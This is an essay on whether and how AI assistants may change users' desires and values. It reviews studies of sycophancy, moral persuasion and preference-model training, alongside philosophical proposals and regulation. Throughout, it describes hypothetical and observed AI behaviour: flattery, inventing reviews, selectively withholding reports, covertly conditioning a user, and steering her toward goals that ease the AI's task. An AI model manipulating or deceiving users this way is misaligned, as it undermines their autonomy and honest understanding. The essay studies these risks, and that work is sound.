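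A user's regret is an imperfect sign that an assistant disrespected him. A man whose former girlfriend blocks him after reading a message Claude wrote for him may disown the words because they weren't his, or only because they failed. If she had written back warmly, he might have thought Claude had expressed his feelings perfectly.

Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in their main sample of value judgements that had actually become distorted, the category closest to engineered preferences. They don't conclude that there were none. Their method depends on people noticing the distortion and mentioning it in the same conversation, but a person whose standards have changed may see nothing to regret. The study also can't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it would miss a change as slow as Mara's conditioning.

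The method also relies on a contested idea of authentic values. Sharma and colleagues see values as deep guiding principles that people must discover for themselves, so they treat handing a moral question to an AI as a risk. But a person could endorse handing over the question after careful thought, and on Frankfurt's theory the resulting judgement might then be entirely their own.

In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It became more common even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took months. Users may also have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the study can't separate these explanations.

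### What a preference model rewards

Ratings matter more if developers train on them. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Earlier work, including a 2023 paper by Sharma and others, found that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its choices barely changed as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favoured such answers or fallen if it penalised them. The model sometimes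 chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available, but it had no strong general preference either way.

This is more reassuring than the thumbs-up data, and it falls well short of showing an influence incentive, which would mean that every best policy changes the person. But it should disappoint developers who hoped that ordinary preference training would remove the problem. The test was also noisy. The grading model sometimes passed one answer and failed another that gave the same advice, only because the first added something like "but you know best". An assistant could learn to add those words without leaving people any freer to disagree.

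### Perhaps people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues mention that a robust human desire to defer could also explain their results. Anthropic likewise stresses that users were not passive victims, since they asked "what should I do?" or "write this for me" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. If Mara is sick of chapter nine and wants somebody else to decide whether to cut it, an AI that decides gives her what she wants, and her thumbs-up accurately reflects that. Constantly returning the decision to her could be disrespectful too, or at least irritating.

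This explanation fits scripts and moral verdicts better than it fits false beliefs. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through flattering agreement with what they already thought. Someone who asks "am I crazy?" about a supposed conspiracy and reads "CONFIRMED" is getting their own opinion back, not deferring to a better judge. If they took the reply for an independent opinion, they didn't get what they asked for.

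People may also want to defer because they are going through a hard time. Disempowerment potential was more common when users seemed vulnerable or dependent on the assistant, and about 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Deferring at such a time may be sensible, but it is weaker evidence of what they generally want.

### Flattery that passes for objectivity

Unlike the Claude data, an experiment can compare how similar people rate different answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the others talked to a non-sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version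 judged themselves about one point more in the right than the others did and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again.

In *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants called the flattering and unflattering AIs objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know these models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

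Both AIs may have influenced people, though, since the comparison had no group without an AI. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Another experiment, with 804 people, partly addresses this second problem by using written conflicts in which Reddit users had agreed that the narrator was at fault. Flattery had an even larger effect there, and readers again preferred it.

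### Judgements and values that move

Flattery mostly confirms what people already think, but an AI can also move their moral judgements in a chosen direction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Hong Kong in which 53 people rated, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then spent five minutes talking to a chatbot, which argued for leniency if they had rated the act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five. Among the 47 who answered again two weeks later, the average rating for acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings hardly changed when people had instead chatted about neutral topics, such as preferring dogs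 or cats.

Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it no more convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but this doesn't follow, because people can like a chatbot that they know is trying to persuade them. The sample is also small, and high or low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, although the researchers report that their checks ruled this out. How the chatbot picked a side is more telling. It argued against whatever the person had said, regardless of which view had better reasons behind it. On Klenk's account, this carelessness about reasons makes the influence manipulative, and it wasn't reflected in how much people liked the chatbot.

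An AI may be able to shape people's values without taking a side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers facing dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where a partner doesn't want to live. Before writing, 150 talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

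Relative to the readers, people who had talked to an AI shifted towards personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation. Most of the shift came from giving more weight to values such as achievement and power. It had disappeared by the next task, which nobody did with an AI, so it looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of character. Even a brief shift could affect a lasting decision, though, such as whether to accept a job. Rahman and colleagues also asked for seven ratings of the AI, including its quality, likeability and trustworthiness. These didn't significantly predict who had shifted, but the study was too small to rule out a modest connection. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which could explain some of the effect.

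Autocomplete can have a similar effect on political opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about public issues while an AI offered slanted suggestions. Their stated attitudes then moved towards the views those suggestions favoured. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise this is happening.

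People don't accept everything an AI tells them, however. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. This suggests they were still using their own judgement, and changing someone's mind with a good argument may be entirely respectful. People's approval is least informative when an AI influences them by emphasising or selecting information, or by suggesting the next few words of a sentence, because they then have no argument to judge.

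### The first day and the twentieth

People's approval of an AI also depends on when somebody asks them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and keen to form a relationship and others cold and formal. On a 100-point scale, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Over the four weeks, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, and the researchers detected no benefit to their psychological or social health.

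Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings like those developers use in training overestimate how much people will approve of this warmth in the long run. Later approval isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because people have become attached by then. A company that asked users after one session whether they were enjoying themselves, and after twenty whether they wanted to continue, could get two favourable answers from someone whose enjoyment was fading.

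The clearest evidence of a changed preference is about whether people want to talk to an AI or a human. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people which they would rather discuss an emotional experience with, an AI or a human stranger, and then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes, 70% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. This effect held even for people who had originally asked for a human.

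In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 32% to 43%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72%. (People could choose both.) Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share changed much. The trial measured what people said they preferred at the end of the month, not whom they turned to or whether the preference lasted.

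Some of this is probably learning. In the five-minute experiments, people found AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected, which gave them a reason to go back. But Shi and colleagues point out that people often turn to an AI because no human is available, and a preference formed this way may be adaptive, like the fox's. If Mara talks to her AI about the novel every night because her friends are asleep, she may come to prefer it to them. She would give it a thumbs-up whether she had found a better listener or had just got out of the habit of ringing her friends.

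## Changing desires while respecting the person

Suppose no AI had changed Mara's desires. After a third bad winter with chapter nine, she decides she would be happier if she cared less about being a novelist. She leaves the manuscript with a friend, takes a Saturday job at a plant nursery and makes herself learn about soil. Two years later she loves gardening and seldom thinks about the book. Her desires now match those of the Mara whose AI rewired her overnight, but few people would say anyone had wronged her. An AI that changed people's desires respectfully would presumably have to do something like what she did.

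### Planning one's own character

Jon Elster uses the term "character planning" for cases where a person notices the limits on her options and deliberately shapes her wants so that she can satisfy them. The fox who decides the grapes are sour also ends up wanting only what he can have, but Elster thinks the fox's change threatens autonomy and the planner's doesn't. Colburn finds three explanations of this difference in Elster's work and thinks none of them succeeds.

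One explanation of the difference between the fox and the planner is that his change is purely causal, while she engineers hers. But Mara's Saturdays at the nursery were causes too. Another is that the fox doesn't notice what is happening to him, but the same is true of ordinary hunger. A third is that drives shape the fox's wants, while preferences about preferences shape the planner's. This fits Mara, who wanted to want something else. But Marilyn Friedman's obedient wife also has a preference about her preferences, and it would be odd to call her a character planner when that preference may suppress her reluctance to wash the dishes without her noticing.

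Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, argues that a planner ends up with coherent preferences and the fox doesn't. The fox turns against these particular grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good, whereas a planner can also revise the reasons behind her preferences. Colburn instead uses the test for covert influence, which the fox's change fails. Character planning never has to stay hidden from the planner. For example, Mara could tell her friends the whole story of the nursery and still love plants.

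Both proposals describe the fox well, but a capable AI could reproduce the merits they attribute to the planner. It could revise Mara's desires and reasons together so that they fit, then tell her what it had done. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster quotes at the head of *Sour grapes*, remarks that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist sees the grapes as they are and works on the desire. An AI that removes Mara's wish without lying to her about novels also leaves her with an accurate view of them, but she did not do the work on the desire herself. Elster says in passing that the source of the fox's change is not in the person. That is vague, but it describes what the rewired Mara lacks better than the more precise proposals do.

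### A utopia of people who edit themselves

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires, no longer takes practice. Superintelligent AI has arrived safely, no practical task requires human effort, and human nature is fully malleable. In a review of the same title, Hammerton (2024) describes some of the book's examples, such as tiny robots that exercise people's bodies while they sleep and AI-directed brain editing that gives them skills without study. The inhabitants' main difficulty is that nothing they do makes any difference.

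People who feel that their lives lack purpose could edit themselves to feel otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that this wouldn't be hard, since people already describe drug trips and mystical visions as the most meaningful experiences of their lives. The objection is that the edit would only remove their dissatisfaction without addressing its cause. Nietzsche's last men, who say that they have invented happiness, seem contemptible for much the same reason. A feeling of purposelessness may be accurate, and removing it would then keep people from noticing a real problem.

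Bostrom's simplest answer is that such lives could be very good even if they had little meaning. People could have intense pleasure, experiences of great beauty, and better minds to appreciate them. He also thinks that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, whereas the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that people must also produce something of value. Hammerton replies that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh rich experience against a shortage of meaning.

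Another answer is what Bostrom calls artificial purpose. AI could design tasks that stretch people, and someone who acquired a wish to climb Everest would then have something to do. A helicopter could take her to the summit, but that is already possible today, and climbers don't count it as climbing Everest. *Book Review* describes how Bostrom tries to satisfy readers with increasingly strict standards for what counts as cheating. For those who need to make a difference to somebody else, one person could pledge to be sad unless another reaches the summit. The reviewer finds this gimmicky and prefers an idea Bostrom mentions almost in passing, zones without the technology where a climber who falls really dies.

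Artificial purpose answers the charge better than an engineered feeling does, because the climber has a real aim and can fail. The smoke alarm comparison is also weaker in Bostrom's world. If nothing there needs doing, the alarm would ring for ever with no fire to put out, and switching it off would be sensible. Mara's dissatisfaction, though, is about chapter nine, which she or an honest editor could still improve.

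The book also has a story about a being that doesn't choose how it is changed. A rich man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. Since a heater has no preferences, the trustees add an AI to it and gradually make it intelligent. A character then asks what they should have done if the heater had asked at the start to be disconnected and remain a heater. By the time it could ask, they had already changed it. The utopians at least begin with desires of their own, which they can use to decide what to become.

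### When the AI does the work

In Bostrom's world, AI does much of the editing, so even a utopian who plans her own character needs help. There are three ways an AI could help Mara stop wanting to write, and each raises a different worry.

The AI could carry out a change she had decided on, like a hypnotist hired by a smoker. But her instructions will be incomplete. "Make me care less about the book" leaves open how much less, what she should care about instead, and whether she should still enjoy other people's novels. At the nursery she could settle these questions as she went along, and she could have left after a month if she hated it. An AI that makes the whole change in one night has to settle them for her or ask her about each one first.

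The AI could also suggest the change to Mara. A friend might do that too, and she can say no. But the AI's task is to leave her satisfied, and that becomes much easier if she agrees. A landlord who suggests that his tenant learn to enjoy the cold may be right, but he should first offer to fix the boiler. Similarly, the AI should offer to help Mara with the novel before it offers to help her stop wanting one, and it should tell her which would be less work for it.

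The hardest case is an AI that supplies the reasons for changing a desire. Character planning starts from a preference about one's preferences, and the AI may have argued Mara into that preference. If its arguments were sound, this is ordinary persuasion. But an assistant that knows her well can also make claims about her character that she may find hard to check. Lang (2025) warns in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that people may give a machine unwarranted authority even about their own values, and that a belief it implants can then become self-fulfilling. For example, if the assistant falsely told Mara that she had never really enjoyed writing, she could stop enjoying it because she believed the claim.

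### Following people's wishes about how they change

The most direct way to make an AI's influence resemble character planning is to ask people how they want to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that an AI could consult. Meta-preferences, like Frankfurt's second-order desires, are about which preferences to have, while preference-change preferences are about how preferences form. Someone who wants to like exercise might welcome a running club's influence but not a hypnotist's.

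Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, explain why an AI needs to know which preferences people want to have. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but it might not help a man who was content to dislike them. The influence could be identical in both cases, so studying what causes a change won't reveal whether it is welcome. They propose that a system should predict how a recommendation will change the user and ask before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents.

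This standard allows the AI to help honestly with Mara's novel and to remove the wish if she asks. It forbids the invented reviews and the rewiring, assuming she doesn't want to be lied to or operated on without her consent. But it may give her little protection from influences she has never considered. Few people, for example, have a settled view about whether an assistant may choose the order in which it passes on readers' reports. If the AI asks Mara, its wording may determine her answer, as it could when the AI asked for her consent.

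Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could target people's meta-preferences first and then change their ordinary preferences with permission. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a burger bar on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences harder to alter by accident, but it is less reassuring when an AI has years to work on them.

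### Legitimate change and the norms of a role

Perhaps the standard should concern how the change happens, whatever the person thinks of it. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he keeps listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, and there is nothing wrong with that, so the difference in legitimacy must lie in how they got there. Ammann's provisional criterion is how far the person directs the process and remains able to slow, stop or redirect it.

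The nursery was legitimate by this criterion, but the overnight rewiring wasn't. Honest help with the novel passes, while the invented reviews fail because Mara can't direct a process whose results the AI has faked. The criterion also explains why it would be wrong for an AI to hide the nursery's advertisement to protect her literary ambition. The answer is less certain if she asks for the operation, because she directs the decision but can't change course during the night. Some good changes may have to happen without a pause. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean passing up good changes, such as pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful.

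An AI could technically meet the criterion by giving Mara control over things that don't matter. She might choose the pace of her evenings outdoors, which flowers to start with, and whether to cut her writing on Tuesdays or Thursdays, while every option led her away from the book. To rule this out, we would have to check whether her choices could have led to an outcome the AI wasn't steering her toward.

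In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They propose that an AI should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that all stakeholders negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

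People already have a fair idea of how an editor should behave. A good editor cuts chapters, argues about endings and may say that a book isn't working, but she doesn't try to change the novelist's mind with forged reviews or brain surgery. These norms have an important advantage over most objectives that score an AI by somebody's preferences, because an AI that is held to them can't make a forbidden act permissible by getting Mara to want it.

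It might do so by changing its role, though. A therapist may properly help a client let go of an ambition that is making her miserable, and a general-purpose assistant may be an editor and, hours later, something like a therapist. If it can choose its role, it can choose the one whose norms allow what it was already disposed to do. Over a longer period, assistants may also shape the views of the people who negotiate the norms. If those people agreed that assistants may quietly reduce their users' ambitions, their agreement would be weak evidence that this was acceptable, for the same reason that Mara's approval is.

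### Limits on the whole path

Kanwal and Tran hold that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should govern the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over time, using only policies that satisfy five constraints. No single constraint is enough to stop the AI from replacing Mara's wish.

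| Constraint | What it requires | How an AI could meet it and still replace the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of preference don't conflict too much over time | Remove whichever preference conflicts with the rest |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person has little to regret | Change the standards by which she looks back |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay near where a baseline policy would have left them | Use a baseline in which she would have given up anyway |
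| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow | Alter her motives without lying to her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it favours keeping her options open | Make her easy to predict |

Together they are stricter. Epistemic integrity forbids the invented reviews, and bounded influence is the main obstacle to rewiring. If θₜ is Mara's state of preference on day t, π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the baseline policy, her divergence on that day is

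Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E is the average over everything that might happen under a policy and d is a measure of distance. The AI must keep Δ(t) at or below a limit δ_max every day, and the sum of all the daily divergences at or below a budget B.

If the committed novelist is at 0, the contented gardener is at 1, and the baseline leaves Mara at 0, then overnight rewiring would break a δ_max of 0.2 at once. Kanwal and Tran's formula caps her distance from the baseline on any day, so the AI could never take her past 0.2. This is stricter than their description of δ_max as a cap on how far she may shift in a single step, which suggests that an AI could take her all the way to 1 in small steps. Under the formula, slow conditioning would fail too. But so would passing on twenty readers' honest reports, if these persuaded her to give up a novel she would otherwise have continued, because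 the formula measures how much she has changed and not how the AI changed her.

More strangely, the budget makes a small, lasting lesson harder to justify than a larger, temporary disturbance. If B is 30, a shift of 0.1 that lasts a year uses 36.5 and exceeds the budget, while a shift of 0.2 that wears off after a hundred days uses only 20.

The formula can also miss changes that depend on chance, because it compares averages. Suppose Mara is half-hearted about the book, at 0.5, and the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to make her an obsessive novelist or a contented gardener. Her average state is still 0.5, so Δ(t) is 0 and the AI has used none of its budget. Developers could fix this by averaging the distances instead of measuring the distance between averages.

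Kanwal and Tran sketch the constraints but leave the baseline, limits and measures open. They suggest that an educational AI might use a human tutor as its baseline. They concede that staying close to a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing path includes addiction, and that a developer must then decide which changes count as improvements. A constraint on the amount of influence is still useful as a backstop, because it doesn't depend on what Mara says afterwards.

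### An adviser that argues back

Lang wants an AI that helps people live by their own standards and takes part in their reasoning. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice meant to close the gap between them. In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked. If she hopes to be a strict vegetarian, the AI would remind her of that.

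The difficulty comes when she replies that she no longer cares about being a vegetarian. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong, her values may have changed, or she may still care and be making excuses because the stew smells good. If the adviser always believes her, it will indulge every excuse, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she has outgrown. Lang thinks that it should ask questions, give its own reasons and expect her to do the same. The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained a change is, the more explanation it should ask for before it updates its model. It can't veto her decision, and it should be open to the possibility that her apparent lapse is a change for the better. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, and an adviser that held him to his considered judgement would have talked him out of it.

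This proposal comes closest to what a good friend does. It permits the AI to tell Mara that the novel isn't working and to question a sudden decision to give it up. It forbids the invented reviews, since the AI has to give its real reasons, and it forbids the rewiring, which involves no reasoning with her. In some cases the AI would even catch another system's tampering, because it would ask Mara a lot of questions if she loved writing on Monday and couldn't explain her indifference on Tuesday.

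However, an AI adviser can close the gap between Mara and the person she hopes to be by lowering her hopes. This might take only a few months of conversations in which it questioned her closely whenever she was enthusiastic about the book and accepted her doubts without comment. Each conversation would look like reasoning together. Lang's diagnostic signs wouldn't help much afterwards, because they treat feeling estranged from an old aspiration as evidence of a genuine change, and the AI would have produced that feeling. One remedy would be to require the most explanation from the adviser when a change makes its own task easier. Someone else would have to check that it complied.

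Lang answers worries about interference by arguing that advertisers, politicians and relatives already influence our values, usually with less consent and oversight. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the AI, unlike an aunt who thinks Mara should give up writing, also keeps the record of what Mara used to want. Lang also suggests that an adviser should by default influence people as little as it can, which seems wise.

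### What the rules cover

Some rules on influence are already in force. Franklin and colleagues quote a draft of Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which would have banned subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The version the EU adopted in 2024, which has applied since February 2025, also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

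The invented reviews could meet every condition except the last, which is harm. They deceive Mara and lead her to stop revising a draft she would have gone on improving. The overnight rewiring probably meets the same conditions. Harm is hard to show in either case because the Act's recitals explain it mainly in terms of physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and Mara is healthy, solvent and cheerful. A lawyer could argue that losing a lifelong ambition is a psychological harm even if it doesn't hurt, but she would have to persuade a court that a person can be badly off without feeling or minding it, which philosophers disagree about. Article 5 therefore doesn't clearly cover a change of desire that leaves the person content.

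The leading laboratories' published principles are broader because they cover influence whether or not it causes harm. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. That describes the AI that sent Mara only the nine bad reports, if keeping her satisfied was its own agenda and not the job that she or the company had given it. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude restricts Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound argument, and rules out techniques that bypass a person's rational agency. Read plainly, this forbids the rewiring no matter how happy Mara is afterwards.

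These documents state what the companies want their models to do, and the companies can revise them. Parts of Anthropic's constitution also rely on tests that a thorough enough change of desire would pass. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, but the AI that explains the operation to Mara is comfortable disclosing it. The constitution also accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and the rewired Mara would say she doesn't mind relying on an AI that knows her so well.
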